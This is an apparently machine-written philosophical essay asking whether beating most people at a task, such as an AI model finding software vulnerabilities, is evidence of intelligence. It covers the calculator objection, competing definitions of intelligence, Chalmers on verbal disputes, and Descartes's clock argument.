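# Is outperforming most people at a task evidence of intelligence?

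## The argument from performance and the calculator objection

According to the argument from performance, a machine that does some demanding task better than most people is intelligent, because people need intelligence to do that task. The usual reply is that a pocket calculator beats nearly everyone at arithmetic, yet hardly anyone calls it intelligent. Both the argument and the reply are old (Descartes made a similar reply about clocks in 1637). Philosophers have mostly debated them in connection with the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a computer can think if it can pass for a human being often enough in typed conversation.

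The dispute became pressing on 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said AI models were better than “all but the most skilled humans” at finding and exploiting software flaws. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman took this to mean that superintelligence had arrived early, “at least in this area”. The computer scientist Cal Newport replied in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that language models had been doing such work for years and that this one looked like steady progress.

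Newport's reply concerns how good the model is. It does not address the harder question of what would follow if the model were as good as Anthropic said.

### Some security vocabulary

Most mistakes in software are harmless. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make the software do something its owner did not allow. NIST, the US standards agency, lists many official definitions in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, some of which also cover hardware and office procedures. The plainest is an “error, flaw, or mistake in computer software” that leads to unintended behaviour.

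Suppose a program reserves memory for a 64-character name but never checks the name's length. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory, which may hold something the program relies on. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. The missing check is the vulnerability, and an exploit is a working input or program that takes advantage of it. Here, the exploit is a name whose extra characters land in exactly the right place to crash the program or, worse, make it run the attacker's own instructions.

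Finding a flaw, such as the missing check, and building an exploit, such as the poisoned name, are different jobs, and the research group Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against conflating them. Finding a flaw can mean going through a large body of code line by line. Building an exploit starts from a known flaw and requires corrupting memory precisely enough to get a particular result. An attacker needs to do both, but a person or a machine can be good at one and mediocre at the other. “Better than most people at hacking” is therefore two claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. Exploit-building does help flaw-finding in one respect, because a working exploit shows that a suspected flaw is real, whereas a report of odd-looking code may be a false alarm.

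A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. NIST's *zero day attack* defines the corresponding attack as one that exploits a previously unknown flaw. A system that finds a zero-day has probably not copied the answer from a published report. However, the term describes only the maintainers' ignorance, not how hard the flaw was to find. A zero-day may have survived decades of expert review, or it may sit in code that nobody ever read.

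People used programs to find software vulnerabilities long before current AI systems existed. A fuzzer, for example, rapidly feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. The simplest fuzzers have no information about what the software is for. Anthropic recalls in its technical post on Mythos Preview that when people first ran fuzzers at large scale, some worried that attackers would benefit.

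A large language model works differently. It is an AI system that learns to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text and code, and its developers usually train it further to carry out tasks. It can read the source code itself, suggest where something might go wrong, and write a program to test the idea. This difference can affect results. Anthropic credits Mythos Preview with finding a flaw in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

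### The argument and its parody

Laid out in steps, the argument is short:

1. The system does the task better than most people.
2. People need intelligence to do the task.
3. So the system is intelligent.

Step 1 is a matter of measurement, and for software vulnerabilities the bar is lower than it sounds. Most people cannot read code at all, so a computing student in the second year of a degree also finds flaws better than most people do. This is presumably why Anthropic drew its comparison with skilled humans. But the size of the lead does no work in the argument anyway. If people need intelligence for a task, then a machine that merely equals a competent person at it raises the same question as one that wins by a mile. (A calculator wins by many miles.)

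The argument depends mostly on step 2. This step is easy to believe of security research, which takes years to learn and involves working out what a programmer failed to foresee. But it describes only how people manage the task, and leaves open whether something else could manage it by other means. To reach step 3, the argument needs only one more premise, which its users seldom write down: whatever does a task for which people need intelligence is itself intelligent.

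The calculator objection is a parody, meaning an argument of the same form that leads somewhere its audience will not go:

1. A calculator does arithmetic better than most people.
2. People need intelligence to do arithmetic.
3. So a calculator is intelligent.

Steps 1 and 2 look true. Psychologists have long put arithmetic problems in intelligence tests, and they would have little reason to if the problems had nothing to do with intelligence. If the conclusion is false, then the unwritten premise that both arguments rely on is false, and the original argument loses its support too. But the parody cannot show that language models lack intelligence, because a bad argument may still have a true conclusion.

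A closer parody of the argument uses a fuzzer, a program that tests software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. A fuzzer tries inputs, and finds certain kinds of crash, faster than any person could. Step 2 stays exactly the same, since the task is still finding flaws in software, but few people would conclude that the fuzzer is intelligent.

A defender of the argument can accept the conclusion and call the calculator intelligent in a very small way. In a 2026 article in Nature, the philosophers and scientists Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks refer to calculators and chess programs as "narrow" intelligences. The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects that this assumes the point in dispute, since critics of AI hold that a calculator only mimics intelligence and has none, narrow or otherwise. He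 is right that calling a calculator intelligent doesn't show that it is. But a critic who uses the calculator as a counterexample also needs a reason for saying that it has no intelligence at all.

The defender could also deny that arithmetic takes intelligence, because long division is a recipe and anyone who follows the steps gets the answer. The defender then has to show that hunting for vulnerabilities isn't just a longer recipe. This shifts the argument from how well the system performs to how it gets its results.

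The most common reply in 2026 is that a calculator is a narrow system, limited to a single task or a small family of tasks, while Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model for these security skills, which emerged from broader improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The contrast with a calculator is real. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, drew it in Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick* (2024), saying that the calculator is much "smarter" than people at arithmetic and much less capable at higher mathematics. Yet none of the three steps above refers to generality, the range of different tasks and situations in which a system does well. A defender who adds it is making a different and perhaps better argument, which relies less on beating people at one task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial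 Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that excellent performance on one type of task cannot justify assumptions about broad capacities beyond it.

The microwave, often mentioned alongside the calculator in these exchanges, is a weaker example. It heats soup faster than a person with a stove, but the person needs perhaps a little intelligence to work the stove, and the stove does the heating. The microwave version therefore already has trouble at step 2, which the calculator version passes. It works against the view that outperforming people at any task is a mark of intelligence, but it is hard to find anyone who holds that view.

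Not every argument from the April announcement relies on the model outperforming people. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, held that the results should put to rest the idea of AI as "glorified autocomplete", because a model that finds flaws no human has documented is adding to knowledge and not repeating it. This argument depends on the flaws being new, and would be just as strong if the model were slower and clumsier than a human expert. The calculator objection does not apply to it, because nobody claims that calculators merely repeat memorised answers. Its conclusion is also more modest, since a system could do more than repeat its training data and still fall short of intelligence.

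### Sufficient, constitutive, evidential

Someone who says that a machine's performance “shows” intelligence may mean any of three things, and the calculator bears on each of them differently.

The strongest claim is that superior performance guarantees intelligence. A single counterexample would refute this, and the calculator is meant to be one. A more elaborate candidate is Blockhead, a creature imagined by the philosopher Ned Block. It behaves exactly like a person but runs on a lookup table, a stored list that pairs every possible input with a ready-made output. Many take Blockhead to show that no behaviour, however impressive, guarantees intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* is less sure, and points out that Blockhead does at least process information.

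A constitutive claim holds that doing tasks well is part of what intelligence is, as being unmarried is part of being a bachelor. Plenty of unmarried people are not bachelors, and someone who holds this view can likewise deny that a calculator is intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel offer a definition of this kind, on which a system has general intelligence to the extent that it can use information to reach many different goals in many different settings. General intelligence in this sense depends only on performance, but a calculator that only does arithmetic covers very little of that range of goals and settings.

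One can also accept that performance is sufficient for intelligence but deny that intelligence consists in performance. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science attributes this view to Turing. On its reading, doing well in the imitation game was enough for thinking, but a thinking machine might do badly at it, so the game did not define thinking. Feser rejects both claims. He holds that intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. Skill at mathematics or science results from that capacity but is not the capacity itself, just as water is clear and liquid at room temperature because of its chemical make-up. Heavy water looks the same but has a different make-up.

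The evidential claim is the most cautious. Performance is evidence of intelligence if good performance is more likely from an intelligent system than from an unintelligent one. Such evidence can fall well short of proof. A wet pavement is evidence of rain, even though a street-cleaning lorry can also wet the pavement and rain is not the same thing as a wet pavement. Evidence can also be strong or weak, and it can be overturned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in the Turing test, success in one short conversation with an inexpert judge should raise confidence in a machine's intelligence a little, while success in many long conversations with skilled judges should raise it a lot. All of this evidence would need reassessing if a human turned out to be operating the machine by remote control.

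Shieber (2008), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, describes a tension between two views that the same person can easily hold. Philosophers mostly agree that passing the Turing Test is not sufficient for intelligence. Many also feel that if a machine really did pass the full test, only orneriness would stop anyone from calling it intelligent. These views are consistent if passing is very strong evidence of intelligence but not a guarantee.

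A single counterexample like the calculator is a much weaker objection to the claim that outperforming most people is evidence of intelligence than to the claim that it is sufficient for intelligence. A medical test can likewise be worth taking even if it gives some false positives. To reject the first claim, an objector has to argue that unintelligent machines are about as likely to succeed at the task as intelligent ones. This is plainly true of arithmetic, so a machine's correct sums are almost no evidence that it is intelligent. It may or may not be true of finding vulnerabilities.

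People in this dispute often answer one of these claims by denying another. Chen and his co-authors start with a constitutive claim, informally defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They then argue from evidence. In a University of California summary, Erika Johnson describes their method as a cascade of increasingly demanding evidence, from adequate conversation up through olympiad medals and expert problem-solving, which they judge as people judge one another. Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that success on benchmarks, the fixed sets of test tasks that researchers use to compare systems, does not entail general intelligence. That is true, but a case built on accumulating evidence does not depend on that entailment. According to a University of Sydney article (2026), benchmarks measure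 task performance and not intelligence. This is a fair warning against treating the two as one thing, but performance can still be evidence of intelligence, as a high temperature can be evidence of infection.

That reply does not answer Feser's objection, because he rejects the evidential claim too. He thinks it is a mistake to treat "the machine is intelligent" and "the machine simulates intelligence" as rival explanations of the same performance. He compares computers to stage magicians. An audience does not consider real magic as an explanation, however good the trick, because it knows the magician uses sleight of hand and illusion. He argues that computers work by methods designed to simulate intelligence, so better output is only a better simulation. If he is right about the methods, no record of discovered vulnerabilities, however long, could be evidence of intelligence.

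## What "intelligence" is taken to mean

Feser's objection relies on a particular view of what intelligence is, and anyone with a different view has no reason to accept it. The same is true of most other arguments in this dispute. Five definitions of intelligence cover nearly everything people say in it. The easiest way to compare them is to apply each to the same four machines: a microwave, a pocket calculator, a large language model such as Mythos Preview, and a chess program such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

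### Definitions by performance

The best-known definition in AI research comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) quotes his 1968 description of AI as the science of getting machines to do “tasks that would require intelligence if done by humans”. A calculator, a chess program and a language model all count as AI under this definition, but a microwave probably doesn't, because heating soup doesn't seem to require intelligence.

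But Minsky was defining a field of research, and his wording leaves open whether the machines are intelligent. It comes close to step 2 of the argument from performance (people need intelligence to do the task), and it supports step 3 no better than step 2 does. Chollet thinks this definition harmed the field. Researchers judged programs by how well they did a task and set no conditions on how they did it. The resulting programs did their tasks well but mostly lacked the kind of intelligence the field had set out to build.

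In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define intelligence in a way that applies equally to people, dogs, flies and chatbots. By Chollet's count, they condensed at least seventy earlier definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The range of environments matters as much as the ability to achieve goals. They point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers intervened.

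They then turned the sentence into a formula. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The reward takes the place of a goal, much as a trainer who can't explain a trick to a dog can still give it a biscuit for getting the trick right. The agent's intelligence is then

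$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where the symbols mean the following:

- $\pi$ is the agent, treated as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, whatever has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is a single environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
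- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A random string of the same length almost certainly has high complexity.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment gets in the total. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts, as part of being intelligent. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average under this weighting.

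Suppose there were only three environments: a game that rewards pressing the left of two buttons, a game that rewards switching buttons every turn, and chess. The complexities below are invented and unrealistically small, which keeps the sums easy.

| Environment | Complexity in bits | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left button | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Switching | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
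| Chess | 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.125** | **0.4375** |

The generalist comes out three and a half times as intelligent as the specialist, even though the specialist is perfect at chess and the generalist is only fair at everything.

The result depends heavily on the weights. A different specialist, perfect at the left-button game and hopeless at the other two, would score 0.5 and beat the generalist, and so would a brick resting on the button. The full measure largely avoids this problem because it also includes an almost equally simple game that rewards pressing the right-hand button, where the brick scores nothing. A related problem is harder to avoid, because the length of the shortest program, and therefore the weight, depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter reply that switching languages changes the length by no more than a fixed number of bits,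 which should be small for any reasonable language. But each extra bit halves the weight, so even a ten-bit difference changes it about a thousandfold.

Deep Blue scores very badly on the full measure. Chess takes many more than three bits to describe, so its weight is tiny, and Deep Blue scores little in other environments. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten the learner picks the action with the best record, and otherwise it picks at random. It would be dreadful at chess, but it outscores Deep Blue because it can exploit basic regularities in almost any environment. A calculator and a microwave would presumably score lower than the learner too, but still slightly above zero, since some environments give reward whatever the agent does.

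A language model should score far higher than the other three machines, because people can explain a new game to it in words and it can adjust as it plays. Nobody can calculate the actual scores, though, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition “is not straightforward”.

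By this measure, the calculator objection holds for calculators but not for language models, because language models do well at a much wider range of tasks. A lead over people at one task, however large, adds almost nothing to the total.

Doing better on a particular occasion does not make an agent more intelligent. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty banknotes and, for each one, asks the player to say yes or no. Saying yes wins the note in each of the first twelve rounds, so any sensible player says yes in the thirteenth, and the questioner shoots them dead. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive, doing better despite having played less intelligently.

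*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection matters because without agreed weights, there is no agreed way to total the three scores that the specialist and the generalist each have, and so no agreed ranking of the two.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. Their definition is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they think any attempt to add up the results will be arbitrary. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, they say, and another, about equally plausible, would give it a very different number. So intelligence comes in degrees along a huge number of dimensions, and there is often no answer to which of two systems has more. They also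 warn against using human beings as the standard, because people do well in a small range of conditions, and most human plans would fail quickly in the deep sea or in interstellar space.

The phrase "through the use of information" excludes a basic microwave, which runs until its timer stops and uses no information about the soup. A microwave with a humidity sensor does use such information, because it switches off when the food starts to steam, so on this definition it presumably has a little intelligence. This follows from treating intelligence as a matter of degree, even if it sounds silly. A calculator and a chess program have more, within narrow ranges, and a language model has some across a much wider range. It doesn't matter that none of these machines chose its own goals, since Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that an AI system gets its goals from its makers.

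Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, go further and deny that anything has intelligence in general. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and they argue that this disposition belongs to an agent together with its context, which can include tools, surroundings and other people. One of their examples is a man with Alzheimer's disease who can still find his way to a museum in Manhattan, slowly, because the streets form a grid. He would do it well with a notebook of directions, but he couldn't find his car in a forest without his phone. Similarly, sitting a maths exam with a calculator is a different task from sitting it without one, and requires different skills.

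Intelligence is therefore always intelligence at some task in some context. Suppose one system scores 1.0 on a first test and 0 on a second, while another scores 0.5 on both. Someone who believes in a single scale and counts the tests equally has to call the two systems equally intelligent. Barack and Jaegle would say only which system is better at which test. They treat even scoring well on Legg and Hutter's measure as one more particular task.

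On this view, a chess program is intelligent at chess, given a board and an opponent. When a language model looks for software flaws, with source code to read and a computer to run its tests on, the intelligence is credited to the model, code and computer together. The calculator is easiest to see as part of its user's context, as in the maths exam. The microwave doesn't qualify on its own either, because Barack and Jaegle require an agent to have at least a policy for choosing actions and some apparatus to carry it out.

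Their definition makes the argument from performance valid but trivial. If being intelligent at a task just means being disposed to do it well, then a system that reliably finds flaws is intelligent at finding flaws. Step 2, about what people need for the task, becomes unnecessary, but we learn nothing about the machine from the conclusion that we didn't already know from step 1.

### A definition by concepts and reasoning

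The definitions so far put little or no restriction on how a machine gets its results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel require it to use information, but they don't say how. Legg and Hutter say plainly that they don't care, and that even a gigantic lookup table would count if it performed well enough. Feser's definition is almost entirely about how the machine gets its results. It requires a machine to form abstract concepts and reason with them, and by that definition none of the four machines has any intelligence.

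Feser's definition alone implies that the microwave isn't intelligent. To reach the same verdict about the language model, he also needs the premise that computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meanings. Someone could accept his definition, reject that premise, and conclude that language models are intelligent in his sense.

Feser separately criticizes the informal definition of intelligence given by Chen and his co-authors, which refers to the cognitive tasks that people can do. On one common usage, he says, a cognitive task is one that requires intelligence. If they mean that, the definition is circular. He also finds it too broad. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that he has found gold, because pyrite fits it too. Similarly, a mere imitation of intelligence could fit a definition that lists only abilities.

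The charge of circularity is the weaker of the two. Chen and his co-authors name the areas they mean, including mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and an examiner can check whether a machine does mathematics without first deciding what intelligence is. Minsky's wording would be circular as a definition of intelligence, but he didn't offer it as one. Legg and Hutter's formula isn't circular, because it uses only actions, rewards and the lengths of programs. The charge of excessive breadth is harder to answer, because no list of tasks will satisfy someone who asks whether the machine does them intelligently or only appears to.

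Feser's own definition has a similar problem. Legg and Hutter discuss the psychologist Lewis Terman's old proposal that intelligence is the ability to carry on abstract thinking, and complain that it only moves the difficulty, because one then has to define abstract thinking. The same could be said of forming abstract concepts. Feser gives an answer at length in his book *Immortal Souls*, but people who want to apply his definition to a language model without accepting the rest of his philosophy will need another way to tell when a machine has formed a concept.

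Feser argues that skill at mathematics or language can't be the essence of intelligence, and that this is why immaturity or brain damage can prevent such skill from showing. A reader who commented on his post pointed out that the same conditions can also prevent a person from forming concepts and reasoning logically. Feser could reply that the capacity is still there when something blocks its use, but a defender of the rival definition could say the same about mathematics.

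The table gives the verdicts side by side. Some of them are inferences, since not every author discusses all four machines.

| Definition | Microwave | Calculator | Chess program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky: does what would take intelligence in people (defines AI only) | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legg and Hutter: achieves goals in a wide range of environments | Almost nil | Almost nil | Very low | Much higher, but nobody can compute it |
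| Chilson and Schwitzgebel: uses information to achieve goals | A speck at most | Some, very narrow | Some, narrow | Some, over a wide range |
| Barack and Jaegle: is disposed to do a given task well in a given context | No, but part of a context | Mainly as part of its user's context | Yes, at chess | Yes, task by task |
| Feser: forms concepts and reasons with them | No | No | No | No |

### Barring the word

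The verdicts in the calculator column range from "yes" to "no", although all these authors could agree on everything a calculator does. That is a typical sign of a verbal dispute, in which people agree about the facts and differ only over what to call them.

*Verbal Disputes* (2011), by the philosopher David Chalmers, opens with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north, then east, then south, then west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. Once James separates the two meanings, there is nothing left to argue about.

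Few disputes can be sorted out this easily, because people often can't say exactly what they mean by a word. Chalmers therefore recommends a method that doesn't require definitions. The two sides stop using the disputed word and its obvious synonyms, then look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. As a rough test, a sentence is part of the original dispute if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to settle the original question too. If such a sentence exists, the dispute is at least partly about the world; otherwise, it is probably only about the word.

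Chalmers allows one exception. Some concepts may be so basic that people cannot state a real disagreement without the word for them. He suggests moral terms as an example. If a language's only moral word were "good", barring that word could end a moral argument without resolving it.

If Feser and Chen had to describe a pocket calculator without the words "intelligent", "smart" and "cognitive", they could agree that it gets sums right, can't do anything else, and has no idea what a number is. They would seem to have nothing left to disagree about. Whether a calculator has "narrow intelligence" or none therefore looks like a question about the word, and Feser's complaint that Chen's side assumes the answer, though fair, matters very little.

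With the language model, however, at least two disagreements about the machine survive. One is whether it will do well at other tasks. Someone impressed by Mythos Preview's security work may expect it to cope with unfamiliar software, or with problems unrelated to software, while a sceptic may expect it to fail. They can argue about this without the barred words, and they can test it. The other disagreement is whether the model works by reasoning. When it reports that a program never checks the length of a name, it may have worked out what would follow from a longer name, or it may have produced text that resembles such reports.

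The word "reasoning" may also need to be barred, and Chalmers says to repeat the procedure when that happens. The two sides could then ask whether some state inside the model tracks how much memory the program has reserved, and whether changing that state would change the model's report. Researchers can investigate both questions. The answers would probably not satisfy Feser, since he would deny that any state of a computer is about memory, or about anything else. Meaning may be one of Chalmers's basic concepts, in which case there may be no simpler terms in which to continue the argument.

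Breadth of ability matters a great deal in the dispute between Chen and a sceptic about benchmarks, but it is irrelevant to the dispute between Chen and Feser, because Feser could watch a machine succeed at every task and still call it a simulation.

Legg and Hutter use "intelligence" for successful performance, which they describe as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and abstract thought. Feser uses it for the capacities themselves, and describes skill at mathematics and science as their effect. Chalmers would have them use two words, say intelligence₁ for wide-ranging success and intelligence₂ for forming concepts and reasoning with them. They could then agree that language models have a good deal of intelligence₁. On intelligence₂, Legg and Hutter say that whether a system understands what it is doing matters to them only so far as it affects measurable performance. They and Feser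 still disagree, but largely about which of the two is worth caring about.

The calculator objection holds up rather well when the word "intelligence" is barred. The argument from performance relied on an unstated premise, that whatever does a task for which people need intelligence is itself intelligent. Without the barred word, the premise has to be more specific. It could be that whatever does such a task will also do well at other tasks, or that whatever does such a task does it by reasoning. The calculator is a clear counterexample to both versions, and nobody can now save them by granting it a little "narrow intelligence". But it doesn't show that a language model will fail at other tasks, or that the model doesn't reason.

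Some evidence suggests that disputes about AI are partly verbal. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in an early frontier model, and many people objected. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that the two sides largely agreed on what the model had done and disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence. The paper compares "intelligence" with what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, which competent speakers keep disputing because the concepts combine description with appraisal. If the comparison holds even in part, better models alone won't end the argument.

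This is not a reason to dismiss the whole debate as a confusion over words. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* notes that accusing philosophers of such confusion carries a heavy burden of proof, since they are known for choosing their words with care. In the debate about language models, the accusation is at most half true.

### Praise, moral standing and harm

Barring the word also removes the praise that goes with it. Calling a colleague intelligent both describes and compliments them, and Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, classes the word among what philosophers call thick concepts. He traces how people have long used ideas about mental ability to justify the power of some over others. Aristotle held that a person who lacks reason is a slave by nature. In 1923 the psychologist Carl Brigham used intelligence tests of US Army recruits to rank races, and he later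 admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences had no basis. Cave argues that the word still suggests rank, and he thinks this contributes to the fear that a machine more intelligent than people would dominate them. He takes no position on the science of intelligence testing and says that this history doesn't discredit all of it.

This may partly explain why an argument about calculators gets heated. A critic who refuses to call a language model intelligent may be refusing to praise it or to grant it a status. Chalmers recognises that disputes over words can matter for such reasons. Philosophers can separate several senses of "torture", but whether a community counts an act as torture greatly affects how people respond to it. Similarly, when a contract or regulation depends on whether a system is generally intelligent, somebody has to decide what that phrase covers, even if the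 decision reveals nothing new about the system.

When people call a machine "intelligent", they may partly be deciding whether it matters, for the machine's own sake, how it is treated. This is a third disagreement that survives the ban on the word, and none of the five definitions settles it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel set out two possibilities. If intelligence or the capacity to reason matters morally in itself, an AI system could have a moral claim on people even though its abilities look nothing like theirs. But intelligence may matter only because it tends to go along with something else, such as sentience (the capacity to feel) or membership of a moral community. These may well go together in animals and people, but a machine with a very different design might be highly intelligent without anything mattering to it.

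The second possibility seems to fit ordinary judgements better. A newborn baby can't add two numbers, but nobody thinks this gives it a weaker claim to care than a calculator. Adults who are bad at arithmetic don't have a weaker claim to be spared pain either. If the second possibility is right, outperforming most people at finding software flaws is almost no evidence of a machine's moral standing, even if it is excellent evidence of intelligence. We would need other evidence that the machine can feel.

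The harm a machine can do also doesn't depend on whether we call it intelligent. An overlong name that makes a hospital's server run an attacker's instructions does so whether a person, a fuzzer or a language model wrote it. The reader who questioned Feser about brain damage argued similarly that machines that could do any human job, or invent new ways to wipe out humanity, would have massive consequences whether they were really intelligent or only simulating it. For the people who maintain the server, the useful questions are how many more such flaws the system can find, how quickly, and in whose software.

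## Clocks, calculators and microwaves

Descartes made the calculator objection in *Discourse on the Method* (1637), using a clock as his example. He wrote that some animals do certain things better than people, but that this does not prove they have minds. A clock contains only wheels and springs, yet it keeps time better than even careful people can.

About fifty years earlier, Montaigne argued in *Apology for Raymond Sebond* that animals reason much as people do. One of his examples is a fox that the people of Thrace used to test the ice on a river. The fox puts its ear to the ice and turns back if the water sounds too close. Montaigne thinks it must reason, as a person would, that what makes a noise is moving, what moves is not frozen, what is not frozen is liquid, and liquid gives way under weight. He thinks people's work is clumsier than animals' and still takes all their faculties,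 so he sees no reason to deny animals the same faculties. He says we ought "from like effects to conclude like faculties, and from greater effects greater faculties".

This is the argument from performance. Montaigne states the premise that most people who make this argument leave out, that whatever does a task for which people need intelligence is itself intelligent. He goes further and takes better performance to show a better mind.

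### What Descartes said about the clock

Montaigne expected someone to reply that animals act by instinct, and he asked why we should imagine such a force in them when people feel nothing like it in themselves. Descartes answered in a 1646 letter to the Marquess of Newcastle, which *Descartes on the significance of language* quotes at length. He says that people do act this way when they walk and eat without thinking about it, or put out their hands in a fall even after resolving not to. He adds that sleepwalkers are said to swim across streams in which they would drown if awake. He holds that animals equal or surpass people only in actions that thought does not guide.

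This reply denies step 2 of the argument from performance, that people need intelligence for the task. It works well for breaking a fall but less well for the clock, because the same letter says that a clock tells the time better than "our judgement" does, and judging the hour from the height of the sun presumably takes some thought. The clock is a better objection to Montaigne's other premise. If people need thought to judge the hour and a clock needs none, then a thing that doesn't think can perform a task for which people need thought.

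The *Discourse* explains how that could happen. Descartes imagines a machine built to look and behave like a human being, and reasons roughly as follows:

1. A machine acts only through the arrangement of its parts, which he calls its organs.
2. Each particular kind of action needs its own particular arrangement.
3. Life calls for so many kinds of action that no machine could have an arrangement for every one.
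4. So a machine may do several things as well as people or better, but it will fail at others.
5. Reason has no such limit. It is a "universal instrument", which can serve in any situation.
6. So success at a few kinds of action doesn't show reason, because the right arrangement could produce it.

Descartes's argument depends mainly on the claim that no machine could have enough arrangements. He calls this "morally impossible", which then meant impossible for practical purposes, as opposed to contradictory. The claim is a practical estimate of what could be built, and an informed one, since a few pages earlier he had explained the human heart as a machine whose motion follows from its parts as necessarily as a clock's follows from its weights and wheels. He also drew the stronger conclusion that animals have no reason at all, because they are good at some things and hopeless at others, but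 the clock argument doesn't require it.

Descartes's demand that a machine cope with whatever life brings is now known as the action test. *The cartesian test for automatism* (2001) argues that it is best understood as a test of common sense, and that combined with Descartes's separate test of language, it is stronger than Turing's test. A clock shows why common sense might be the right thing to look for. If a clock is dropped and stops at nine, it will still show nine when the sun is overhead.

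### One machine for many jobs

It was reasonable in 1637 to think that each kind of action needs its own arrangement, since a clock couldn't grind corn unless someone rebuilt it. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes machines without this limitation. A digital computer keeps its instructions in its store, much as a clerk keeps a book of rules, so it can be given a new job by changing the instructions and not the machinery. Given enough speed and storage, a single computer can therefore carry out any computing process, and Turing calls such machines universal.

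Turing thought people had a low opinion of machines because the ones they had seen each had a very limited purpose and were useless for anything even slightly different. People concluded that all machines must be like that. He put the limitation down to a lack of storage. He measured a machine's storage capacity by counting the states it could be in and taking the logarithm to base 2. A wheel that clicks between three positions has a capacity of about 1.6. A clock that ticks once a second round a twelve-hour dial has 43,200 states and a capacity of about 15. The computer then working at Manchester had a capacity of about 165,000.

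Turing overstates his case when he says that a lack of varied behaviour is just a lack of storage. A modern memory stick holds far more than the Manchester machine did, and it does nothing on its own. But his figures undermine Descartes's estimate of how many arrangements one machine could have.

Descartes's claim that a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action still had some force in 1950, because a computer needed a new program for every new task. The arrangement was now in the instructions instead of the wheels. A basic pocket calculator fits his description well, since its maker has permanently fixed its instructions. A language model fits it badly, because people can give the same trained model many different tasks by describing them in words, without writing a program for each one. Whether this makes it a universal instrument, as Descartes called reason, depends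 on how broad its abilities are, which only testing can show.

### Bats, calculators and chess programs

Modern writers usually use a calculator as their example instead of a clock. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a passage from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which says that bats interpret sonar signals better than people, calculators outperform people in arithmetic, and chess programs beat them at chess. Bostrom argues that these specialised systems are useful but don't raise the profound issues that a machine with enough general intelligence to replace people in every domain would. He does not deny that a machine could have a mind.

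Zachary Lipton had a similar purpose when he contrasted the calculator's skill at arithmetic with its weakness at higher mathematics. He told Axios that the general AI models of 2024 had "remarkably broad capabilities", but that "smart" was a bit too human a word for them. His contrast is pointed because the calculator's skill doesn't extend even to a subject closely related to arithmetic.

Bostrom's bat differs from the machines because most people would say that a bat has some intelligence. It therefore can't serve as an example of something that outperforms people and has none. But it does show that being superb at sonar reveals very little about what else an animal can do.

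A counterexample works only if people need intelligence to do the task and the machine plainly has none. The microwave, the calculator and the chess program differ greatly in how well they meet these two conditions.

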